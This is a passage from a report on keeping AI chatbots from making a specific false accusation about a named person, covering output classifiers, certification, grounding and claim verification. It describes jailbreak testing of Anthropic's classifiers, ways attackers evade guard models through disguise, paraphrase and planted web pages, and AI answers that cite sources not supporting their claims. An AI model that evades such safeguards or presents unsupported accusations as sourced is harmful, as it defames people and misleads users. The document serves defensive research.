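Even if the system recognised every question about the architect, a user might ask for a list of local fraud cases and the model might include her. To guarantee that the whole system never makes the claim, the developer would have to take every answer from approved texts. A company could do that for a customer-service assistant with a few hundred standard replies, but a chatbot restricted in this way would no longer be general-purpose.

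### A limit that holds for every prompt

Emde and colleagues propose domain certification, which lets a model write freely but certifies a cap on the probability of each possible answer. They designed it to keep users from tricking narrow-purpose chatbots, such as those that give health advice, into doing something else.

Their algorithm, VALID, uses two models. The main model, L, is a capable general one. The guide model, G, is much smaller, has learned only from text on the permitted subject, and never receives the user's prompt. For a prompt x, L drafts an answer y that is N tokens long. The system accepts the draft if

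log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

where L(y | x) and G(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the draft. The developer sets k. On average, each token may be at most 2ᵏ times as probable under L as under G. If the draft fails this test, L tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system abstains.

The cap follows from the test. The system can output y only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and it has at most T chances to do so. Therefore, for every prompt,

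probability of y ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can raise the cap. If a hostile user makes L more likely to write a forbidden answer, the gap between L and G grows and the system rejects the draft.

For example, if k is 2 and T is 1, each token may be up to four times as probable under L as under G. Suppose L gives each token in a ten-token answer a probability of 0.1. If the answer is on the permitted subject and G gives each token 0.05, the ratio is two and the system accepts the answer. If the answer is off the subject and G gives each token 0.01, the ratio is ten and the system rejects it. The cap for the second answer is (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion.

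Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of the off-topic texts had a cap below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical test, the main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the guide had 184 million. Achieving a cap of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic text in the test set meant wrongly rejecting 15% of on-topic texts.

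Tighter caps made the medical system much less useful. Without a certificate, the main model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. When Emde and colleagues gave credit only if the system also accepted the correct answer, the score was 66.7% with a cap of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a cap of 10⁻¹⁰. They suggest a cap of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year.

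However, each of their caps applies to a single string, and the architect needs a limit on the claim in any wording. The developer would have to add up the caps for every string that asserts it. If a short paragraph has ten places where any of ten wordings would do, there are 10¹⁰ versions of the same accusation. With a cap of 10⁻¹⁰ on each, the total is 1, which sets no limit because no probability can exceed 1. The true risk may be far smaller, but the certificate does not show it. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list all the forbidden strings or do this sum, so they report the highest cap in a finite sample of those strings.

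The guide model is also poorly suited to blocking an accusation. Emde and colleagues warn that it may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings, such as "She was convicted of fraud" and "She was never convicted of fraud". A guide could still help a chatbot that discusses only building design, because it would give a low probability to any sentence about a conviction. But a general chatbot that should report the other woman's crime needs a guide trained on such reports, and that guide would give a high probability to "Nora Pellworth was convicted of fraud". The guide's input doesn't include the question, so the probability would be the same whichever Nora Pellworth the user asked about.

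## Classifiers that approve or block each answer

A list of banned words can block "She has no fraud conviction" and still miss "She went to prison for swindling her clients". A classifier gate can avoid both errors because it learns from examples which sentences accuse the architect. But nobody can write down the exact rule it learns, so the developer has to measure how often it is wrong.

### Building a gate for one claim

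*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For the architect, the forbidden list would contain only the target claim, in any wording. The permitted list would include denials, corrections of the error, accurate reports about the other Nora Pellworth, and everything about the architect's buildings. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential for limiting how many harmless requests a classifier blocks.

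A language model then writes the training examples. Sharma and colleagues used a model that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, since an ordinary one might decline to write the forbidden examples. For the architect, the model would write thousands of questions about both women, with some answers that make the accusation and some that don't. Software then paraphrases and translates these examples to produce many more. In Anthropic's experiments, classifiers generally became more accurate with more training text, more kinds of rewriting and a larger underlying model.

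A classifier that blocks one claim particularly needs training examples of permitted sentences that closely resemble forbidden ones. The training set should pair the forbidden sentence "The architect Nora Pellworth was convicted of fraud" with a permitted one such as "The architect Nora Pellworth shares her name with a woman who was convicted of fraud". Without such pairs, the classifier could learn to block any text that mentions the name and the crime, which a word list can already do.

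The classifier is usually a language model that the developer trains to output a score p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a text is forbidden. Each example has a label y, which is 1 for an accusation and 0 for anything else. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Training penalises confident mistakes most heavily. An accusation scored 0.99 adds only 0.01 to the loss, while one scored 0.01 adds 4.6.

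Finally, the developer picks a threshold, and the gate blocks every text that scores above it. A lower threshold lets fewer forbidden outputs through (misses) but blocks more permitted ones (false alarms). Sharma and colleagues set limits on false alarms first, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. A developer who had promised the architect a low miss rate would have to limit misses first and accept however many false alarms resulted.

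### Checking an answer while the user reads it

Most chatbots display an answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier therefore scored the answer after every token and stopped it once the score passed a threshold. Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier to predict the label of the complete text from every opening portion of each example.

This causes a problem when an innocent text and a forbidden one begin in the same way. "The architect Nora Pellworth was" could introduce an award or a conviction. If half of the training examples with that opening are accusations, the loss pushes its score towards 0.5, although the opening itself is harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, deal with this by multiplying the loss at each position t by a weight:

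w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the raw score at that position, before it is converted to a probability, and τ is a constant. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the classifier can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty.

Cunningham and colleagues also average the raw scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one misleading token does not block an answer. This suits long technical instructions, but "She was convicted of fraud" is only about five tokens long, and a user could read the whole sentence before a running average rose enough to block it. Even a short delay in blocking could let such a sentence through. In Anthropic's first test, a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which is enough to repeat that sentence about 25 times.

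A developer can avoid these problems by holding back the whole answer until the classifier has scored it. The user waits longer, but the system won't cut a correction short after the word "fraud".

### A million answers about Nora Pellworth

Suppose the deployed system gives 1,000,000 answers a year about either Nora Pellworth. A private person would attract far fewer, but round numbers make the calculation easier to follow. Without a gate, 1,000 of these answers would assert the target claim. The other 999,000 are permitted. The table uses invented error rates to show what happens at three thresholds.

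| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accusations shown | Permitted answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 0.02% | 100 | about 200 |
| Medium | 1% | 0.4% | 10 | about 4,000 |
| Low | 0.1% | 5% | 1 | about 50,000 |

At the medium threshold, the gate blocks 990 accusations and about 4,000 permitted answers, so only one in five blocked answers is an accusation. The gate blocks only a small fraction of permitted answers, but permitted answers outnumber accusations 999 to 1.

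The ratio of permitted answers blocked to accusations stopped gets worse as the model improves. If better training reduced the number of accusations from 1,000 to 10 a year, the same classifier would let one through about every ten years. It would still block about 4,000 permitted answers a year, or roughly 400 for every accusation it stopped.

A gate can also have a low false alarm rate while blocking every permitted answer of certain kinds. If about 4,000 of the permitted answers are denials and corrections, a gate that blocked all of them and passed everything else would have a false alarm rate of 0.4%. The developer should therefore measure false alarms separately for denials, corrections and reports about the other woman.

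Ten accusations a year may be too many to support a promise to the architect. For a 95% chance that none of 1,000 potential accusations gets through in a year, the gate can miss only about one in 20,000. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is that low, the developer would have to test the gate on about 58,000 independent accusations without a miss. A language model could write that many, but they might not be worded like the chatbot's own.

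### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published more results from attacks on its classifiers than most developers have. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get around a system's safeguards. Anthropic was mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

The January 2025 system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's output. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and nobody found one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable as a product.

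Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. In automated tests it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, which resemble the forbidden material. The architect's gate would have the same difficulty with questions about the other Nora Pellworth.

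Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public in February 2025. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's web post about the project, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak, so a five-day demonstration would have missed these failures.

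Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. A classifier that blocks the claim about the architect must also see the conversation, because "Yes" makes that claim only in reply to certain questions. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to it.

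In the final version, the first check is a *linear probe*. It takes the numbers that the chatbot's own model computes as it writes, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. This costs almost nothing because the model has already done most of the work. If the probe's score is high, the system calls on a separate classifier and combines their raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

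The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so together they missed fewer attacks than either did alone. The table gives the researchers' results for four systems. A serious failure is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five target questions.

| System | Computing cost of the classifiers (older design = 100) | Serious failures found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
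|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system costs far less to run than the older design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts its cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running one of the company's large models. The evidence that it protects better is weaker, because it depends on so few failures. If the final system had been no better than the older design, the testers would have expected 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes between tests. Experts outside the prize programme did find universal jailbreaks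 for the two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic has since used similar classifiers on much more capable models. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Almost all biology questions went to a less capable model instead. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, retrained the classifier and cut these diversions by about 85%. Better rules and examples can therefore reduce false alarms much further than a developer safely could by raising the threshold. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally caught the harmful material, but published no miss rate with the announcement. For a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a cautious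 setting that blocks some harmless requests.

### From dangerous chemistry to one sentence

Classifying answers about the architect is in some ways easier than classifying answers about weapons. The same biology question might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone developing a weapon, and the right decision may depend on who is asking. Most readers can tell whether a sentence says the architect has a fraud conviction. The developer can also devote a large share of the training examples to one person and one accusation, instead of covering a whole science.

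A single short answer can do the harm. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate how classifiers protect against weapons development. In it, an attacker needs many pieces of information and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. If the attacker needs ten and the chances are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A claim about a named person takes only one answer, so in this model the chance would stay at 60%.

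Published results can hide failures of this kind. An attack that answers one question out of eight does not count as a serious failure in the table above. In the first prize programme, no report answered all ten questions, but more than 30 got at least half of the available detail on the easiest one. In the public demonstration, 339 people passed the first question and only four passed the last. (Anthropic also gives 339 as the total number of participants, so that total may leave out people who failed the first question.) The architect's case consists of one question, so a partial success of this sort by an attacker would be a complete failure of the classifier.

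The same difference affects how urgently a company responds. Anthropic's draft scale for rating computer security jailbreaks gives a technique no points for breadth if it works on only one vulnerability. This makes sense when the danger is a large cyberattack. A technique that only produced the accusation against the architect would be just as narrow, but it would completely break a promise to her that the model would never make that accusation.

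Disguising a request and its answer can also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that use such disguises. On a set of difficult science questions, one reduced the model's accuracy from 74% to 32% and the other to 49%. Errors of that sort could ruin a complicated laboratory procedure, but they give the named person less protection, because even a badly impaired model can produce one sentence about a conviction.

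### Ordinary rewordings and translations

Most users who see the accusation will have asked an ordinary question without trying to defeat a filter, and the model will have happened to word its answer in a way the classifier missed. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how much wording affects a classifier's verdict. They took answers to prompts from a collection about toxic language, had a language model paraphrase each answer, and gave all the versions to six open guard models. They counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict between safe and unsafe.

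When a guard was confident that the original answer was safe, it changed its verdict on at least one paraphrase less than 1% of the time. When it was confident that the original was unsafe, it judged at least one paraphrase safe in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard. One changed verdict among several paraphrases was enough to count, so these percentages are not the share of unsafe paraphrases that a guard missed. The groups of unsafe answers also seem to have been small, judging by percentages such as exactly 50, 60 and 75. Even so, the result is a bad sign for anyone who wants to use one of these guards unchanged, because a chatbot that answers the same question many times will produce many paraphrases.

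Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all versions of an answer a similar score. Averaged over the three confidence groups, the rate of changed verdicts fell from 28–51% to 7–25%. When the training target was the average score across an answer's versions, the guards became more consistent partly by rating nearly everything as safe. A more cautious target avoided this and slightly improved accuracy for five of the six guards.

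The benefit was less clear for styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. The larger versions of two guards, Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, missed fewer reworded unsafe answers but wrongly flagged more reworded safe ones. With Granite Guardian, the share of confidently safe answers whose verdict changed rose from 19% to 27%. A developer should therefore include legal and journalistic styles in the architect's training set, since these are natural ways to write about a conviction.

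A guard that works well in English may do much worse in other languages, although some guards do nearly as well in them. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores for judging chatbot answers. F1 combines the share of forbidden answers that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. One version of the guard model Qwen3Guard scored 79.3 in English and between 76.5 and 79.6 in the other languages listed separately. Llama Guard 4 dropped from 66.4 in English to 46.8 in Arabic, and WildGuard dropped from 74.5 to 44.4.

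These scores cover many types of harmful content, including cases that people would disagree about, so a gate trained for one accusation should do much better. F1 also depends on how common forbidden answers are. A guard with a 1% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate would score about 99 on a test with equal numbers of forbidden and permitted answers. On the million answers about Nora Pellworth, the same guard would score about 33, because most of its alarms would be false. Separate miss and false alarm rates are therefore more useful to the architect than F1. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test of 11 guard models, reports equivalent figures alongside F1.

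A low score in one language may also have a cause other than the language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) warns that most multilingual tests report overall rates that mix the effect of language with differences in prompts, models and the number of attempts. The architect's developer could avoid some of this by translating the same accusations and denials into every language the chatbot supports, then asking native speakers to check that the translations kept the meaning.

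The developer can measure the effect of accidental rewording by sampling ordinary questions. It can collect real questions about either woman, have the chatbot answer them, ask people to label the answers, and compare their labels with the gate's verdicts. The resulting miss rate, with its margin of error, applies to similar future questions.

Once the gate is in use, the developer needs a way to find the accusations it missed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a second check, in which Anthropic's Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding. With a false alarm rate of 1%, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It comes too late to stop an answer the user has already seen, but it can supply new examples for training the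 gate. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out any harmful conversations that both missed.

### People who search for a gap

A classifier's miss rate on ordinary questions does not apply to someone who deliberately looks for answers it will miss, so the developer can only test the classifier with attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, but that figure describes what particular testers achieved with the time and rewards they had, not the probability that the next attacker will succeed.

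Automation has made this search much faster. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the people who had entered its prize programmes for breaking its biological weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human programmes took weeks or months. A test in which paid experts find nothing is therefore less reassuring than it was in 2025. Defenders can also run the same system before release and train the classifier on the attacks it finds.

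Developers can repair a gap once somebody reports it. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's computer security safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier in less than three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. A developer could promise the architect similar repairs within a fixed time, but the 99% figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block a different technique. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and writes in its roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

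## Grounding answers in sources and checking them before release

A classifier gate evaluates an answer using only its wording and the surrounding conversation, so it cannot look up whether a named person was convicted of a crime. Developers can bring in evidence either before the model answers, through retrieval grounding, which adds sources to the model's input, or afterward, through output verification, which checks the answer against sources. A chatbot that searches the web and displays links may do only the first, without checking whether the linked pages support its answer.

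### What search adds

Grounding answers in retrieved sources works well against invented claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for short biographies, with and without the person's Wikipedia page. The page consistently improved the answers. For less well-known people, a small open model did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 when all three had the page. But the researchers always supplied the right page, which a real system would have to find.

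Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six commercial chatbots that run their own searches. Over 14 days in February 2026, they asked each chatbot 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages about same-day BBC reports. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. In a separate test with search switched off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. More than 70% of the errors occurred because a chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant one. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always answered correctly.

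A search for the architect's name will probably return the court record of the other Nora Pellworth, which is the wrong source. A model can also find the right page and still give the wrong answer. According to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times report syndicated in the Miami Herald, Google's AI Overview linked to a hall of fame's website that listed the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but its answer was that there was no record of his induction.

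### Checking a draft about Nora Pellworth

Suppose a user asks about the architect, and the search returns both a profile of her and the other woman's court record. The model drafts this answer: "Nora Pellworth is an architect who designed the city library. She was convicted of fraud."

A verification program first splits the draft into separate claims, replacing "she" with the person's name so that each claim makes sense alone. It looks for evidence for or against each claim, either in the pages the system has already fetched or through a new search. It then uses an *entailment model* to classify each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. Finally, it deletes the claims that lack support and joins the rest into a new answer, or refuses to answer if too little remains.

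The result depends on whether the program checks the name or the person.

| Claim | Evidence found | If it checks only the name | If it checks which woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora Pellworth is an architect | The architect's profile | Supported | Supported |
| Nora Pellworth designed the city library | The architect's profile | Supported | Supported |
| Nora Pellworth was convicted of fraud | The other woman's court record | Supported | Unsupported, so the program deletes it |

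A program that checks only the name therefore approves the target claim and can cite a real court record for it. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found the same failure in a widely used method for scoring factual accuracy. They collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 people or other subjects, and had models write biographies from retrieved passages. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man in American football, but the biography scored 100% because Wikipedia supported each fact for someone named Dick Hanley.

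One proposed solution is to group the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, then check the whole group against documents about a single person. When human annotators did this, the scores of two open models fell by 8% to 16%. The models tested were from 2023, and ChatGPT already did much better than the open ones. The test is still useful for a verification program, which can mistakenly accept a mix of facts about different people whichever model wrote the draft.

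Grouping fixes the Pellworth draft if the program can tell that the court record is about someone else. A record that gives only a name and a date may not be enough to tell. In that case, the developer could require any document cited for the conviction to identify the defendant as the architect. The rule only has to cover this one claim about one woman. If the developer applied it to everyone, it could block a true report about some other architect.

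Deleting claims can also cause harm. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 listed four men called John Estes, and filtering left only a blues guitarist. Suppose a model drafts "Two women are called Nora Pellworth. One is an architect. The other was convicted of fraud." Few documents would mention that two women share the name, so the filtering program might delete the first sentence. If it then joined the others into "Nora Pellworth is an architect and was convicted of fraud", the program itself would have created a false accusation against the architect. The developer therefore needs to check the final text as well as the separate claims.

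The program may also delete "The architect has no fraud conviction", because web pages rarely state that someone has not committed a crime.

The model and the verification program can also make the same mistake for the same reason. If one draft in 1,000 accuses the architect and the program misses 1% of false claims in general tests, the developer might expect one accusation in 100,000 answers. But the model probably wrote the accusation because it had read the other woman's court record, and the program will consult that record too. If the program misses half of these accusations, the rate is one in 2,000.

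### A guarantee about the average answer

Mohri and Hashimoto's method, *conformal factuality*, provides a proven guarantee for this kind of filtering. The developer starts with a *calibration set* of n questions. For each question, the model drafts an answer, a program splits it into claims and gives each claim a confidence score, and people label each claim true or false. The developer then finds the lowest confidence cut-off that removes every false claim from that answer.

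This gives n cut-offs, one for each question. If α is the error rate the developer will tolerate, the developer sorts the cut-offs from lowest to highest and picks the one in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For every new question, the system deletes the claims that score below this cut-off. The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration questions and an α of 10%, k is 90. The new question also has a cut-off that would make its answer true, although nobody knows what it is. If the new question resembles the others, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the cut-offs are ranked together, so there is a 90% chance that the developer's cut-off is high enough. The proof works for any model and any scoring method, but with poor scores the system has to delete many true claims to remove the false ones.

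Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections. Only about a quarter of the original biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that to about 80% but removed roughly half of the claims. To score a claim, the researchers had GPT-4 answer the question five more times and counted how often the claim reappeared. This works well for inventions that change from one answer to the next, like the various stories ChatGPT told about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. It is less likely to catch the accusation against the architect, because the same court record could lead the model to the same mistake every time.

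A guarantee of 80% or 90% is far too weak for the named person. The proof requires the permitted error rate, α, to be at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of labelled answers, so a limit of one in a million takes 999,999 of them. The system would also have to use the strictest cut-off that any of those answers needed, which could delete almost all of the text. The developer could keep more text by counting only the target claim as an error, but would still need about a million labelled answers. Conformal factuality therefore needs large samples, as ordinary testing does.

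The guarantee is also an average over all questions, and Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) point out in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* that it need not hold for a particular type of question. Questions about people who share a name could be one such type. Cherian and colleagues extend an earlier statistical method to address this and improve the scoring so that the filter deletes fewer true claims. A developer who wanted a separate guarantee for questions about shared names would still need enough labelled examples.

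Later versions change what the system does with doubtful claims:

- *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) handles claims that depend on one another, so that the remaining text makes sense as well as being true.
- *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) replaces a doubtful claim with a vaguer one. This could be a bad choice for an accusation, since "She has been involved in a court case" may be true of the architect but still make readers suspicious.
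- *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) favours whole answers with high scores and lets the system abstain. In its tests, the answers were more useful than those left by deleting claims afterwards, especially where the claims depended on one another.
- *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) filters the search results before the model reads them. It aims to keep relevant passages and remove noise, but a search for "Nora Pellworth" could treat both women's documents as relevant.

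### Questions that do not resemble the calibration set

The proof assumes that the new question and the calibration questions are *exchangeable*, which means their order carries no information, as if someone had shuffled them together. A developer can come close to this by calibrating on a random sample of recent user questions. The assumption fails when users start asking different kinds of questions, and it can fail when the developer replaces the model.

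Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4, then used it on answers from a small Qwen model. The share of fully true answers could fall below the target, particularly when the target was high, and the drop was largest for mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target with the Qwen model, but they deleted many more true claims and behaved differently with other models. A developer would therefore need to recalibrate the filter after each change of model.

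In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. Accuracy fell sharply as the share of false claims rose. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set brought accuracy back up to the target, but left many more answers empty. An empty answer counts as true under the guarantee because it contains no false claims, so a system can meet its target by returning empty answers.

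Hostile prompts break the assumption that future prompts resemble the calibration set, because attackers choose them for the results they produce. A hostile wording might produce a high-scoring false claim every time, and a 99.9% guarantee for the average question would still be correct. Adding known attacks to the calibration set covers future attacks only if those attacks resemble the known ones and are about as common.

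People can also ask misleading questions by accident. Suzgun and colleagues rewrote questions about real news to include a subtle false premise, as might happen if a user misremembered a story. Chatbots that had answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly answered only 19% to 70% of these correctly. The worst chatbot answered as if the false premise were true 64% of the time. A user who has confused the two women might ask, "When did the architect Nora Pellworth get out of prison for fraud?" An answer that supplies a date asserts the target claim, even if the date is correct for the other woman. The verification program can detect this only if it checks the question along with the answer.

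### How often answers go beyond their sources

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union produced with the BBC, is one of the largest international studies of AI assistants. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common news questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, a significant sourcing problem in 31% and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

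Sourcing problems included claims missing from the cited page, invented links and answers with no sources. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described some links as "ceremonial citations", which made an answer look well researched but did not support it. One Perplexity answer treated a broadcaster's lack of coverage of an event as evidence that it had not happened. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, so they rarely declined to answer when their evidence was poor.

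These numbers are for older products, which were already showing signs of improvement. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in its earlier study. The questions also included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have caused some sourcing errors that would not occur in ordinary use.

*Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a newer audit of Google's AI Overviews, which the AI company Oumi conducted at the request of the New York Times. Oumi searched Google for answers to difficult factual questions, then used one AI model to check whether each overview was correct and another to check whether the cited text supported every claim. Of 1,609 overviews written with Gemini 3, 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully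 supported. Across all the overviews, the cited text supported 67% of the 4,876 claims.

Oumi also compared Gemini 3 with the older Gemini 2 on 158 questions. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were correct but contained an unsupported claim also rose, from 37% to 56%. A model can therefore become more accurate while its answers become harder to check.

An unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, and acknowledges that Gemini may have read other text. Google objected that the questions came from a test with errors in its answer key and did not reflect what people search for. Oumi also sells tools for building models like its checker, and it reported checking that model by hand on a sample of only 25 accurate overviews. The exact percentages are uncertain, but errors in the answer key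 could not explain why so many correct overviews contained unsupported claims. A link beside an accusation against the architect is therefore weak evidence that anyone or anything has checked the accusation.

### *Keene v. Google*

James Keene, an author and television producer, is suing Google for defamation over an alleged accusation with a false citation. The case is in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois, number 1:25-cv-11431. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the Apple TV series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, describes the amended complaint he filed on 14 October 2026. Keene has not proved the allegations in the complaint.

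According to the complaint, in late May 2025 Google cited Wikipedia for a claim that Keene had several convictions and would spend his life in prison without parole. The complaint says the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. Google allegedly later stated that he was serving life for murdering three women. Keene says he complained on 27 and 31 May and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI.

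The complaint lists four more statements from 2026:

| Date | What the AI Overview allegedly stated about Keene | Same accusation as in May 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June | He is serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina | Yes, with a location added |
| 8 July | He was a successful "drug/gun dealer" | No |
| 27 September | He was a "former drug-dealing kingpin" | No |
| 28 September | He received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy | No |

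Keene says he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was never a drug kingpin. If the allegations are true, the claim about a life sentence reappeared more than a year after his first complaint. A guard against that target claim should have caught the June statement. It would not have covered the other three statements, which make different accusations. To cover those, Keene would need a broader promise or a new target claim each time he found another error.

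Output verification should have caught the first statement easily, because a program could have compared the answer with the source it named. It is unclear from the complaint whether Google ran such a check. The Munich court likewise found that Google's claims about the two publishers appeared in none of the cited sources. Correcting one overview would not have been enough in either case, because identical searches, even seconds apart, can produce one accurate answer and one inaccurate one, according to the Miami Herald.

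In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of Keene's case to proceed. Google had argued in a brief of 12 January, reported by the legal news service Mealey's in *Google* (2026), that its overviews were starting points for research and that a warning that AI "may include mistakes" would keep users from taking them as fact. The judge found that the parties disputed whether the warning had appeared, so he could not settle the matter at that stage. As of 15 October, Google had not responded to the amended complaint.

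### When the source itself is false

Verification can also fail when every step works as intended. If a web page falsely states that the architect was convicted of fraud, a model can repeat this target claim, and a program that checks the answer against the page will find that the page supports it.

Planting such a page can take little effort. The Miami Herald describes an experiment by Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, who published a blog post about an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. A day later, Google's answer listed him first among technology journalists known for competitive eating and cited his victory. Google replied that its systems block most spam and that most such examples involve searches people would not make. That reply is reasonable for the hot-dog example, but people do search for the names of architects they might hire. There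 may also be so few pages about a private person that one malicious post makes up a large part of the evidence.

Sources can mislead even when nobody intends them to. The EBU study found that Perplexity had used satirical columns as evidence without mentioning that they were satire. A news article about the chatbot's original mistake could also mislead if a program extracted "Nora Pellworth was convicted of fraud" and dropped the sentence explaining that the claim was false.

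The developer can reduce this risk by accepting only court records and reports from established news organisations as evidence of a crime. That would exclude the malicious post, but news reports are sometimes wrong, and an old court record may describe a conviction that a higher court has since overturned. Requiring two sources helps only if the second did not copy the first.

If the developer knows which claim it wants to prevent, it can add its own document stating that the architect has no fraud conviction, that a different woman with the same name does, and how to tell them apart. The system would fetch this document for every question about either woman and give it priority over anything on the web. The verification program could then reject a false page about the architect and keep a correct denial that it might otherwise delete for lack of evidence. This still depends on the system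 recognising that a question or draft is about her, which it may fail to do when nobody has used her name.

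## Changing the model: instructions, training, editing and unlearning

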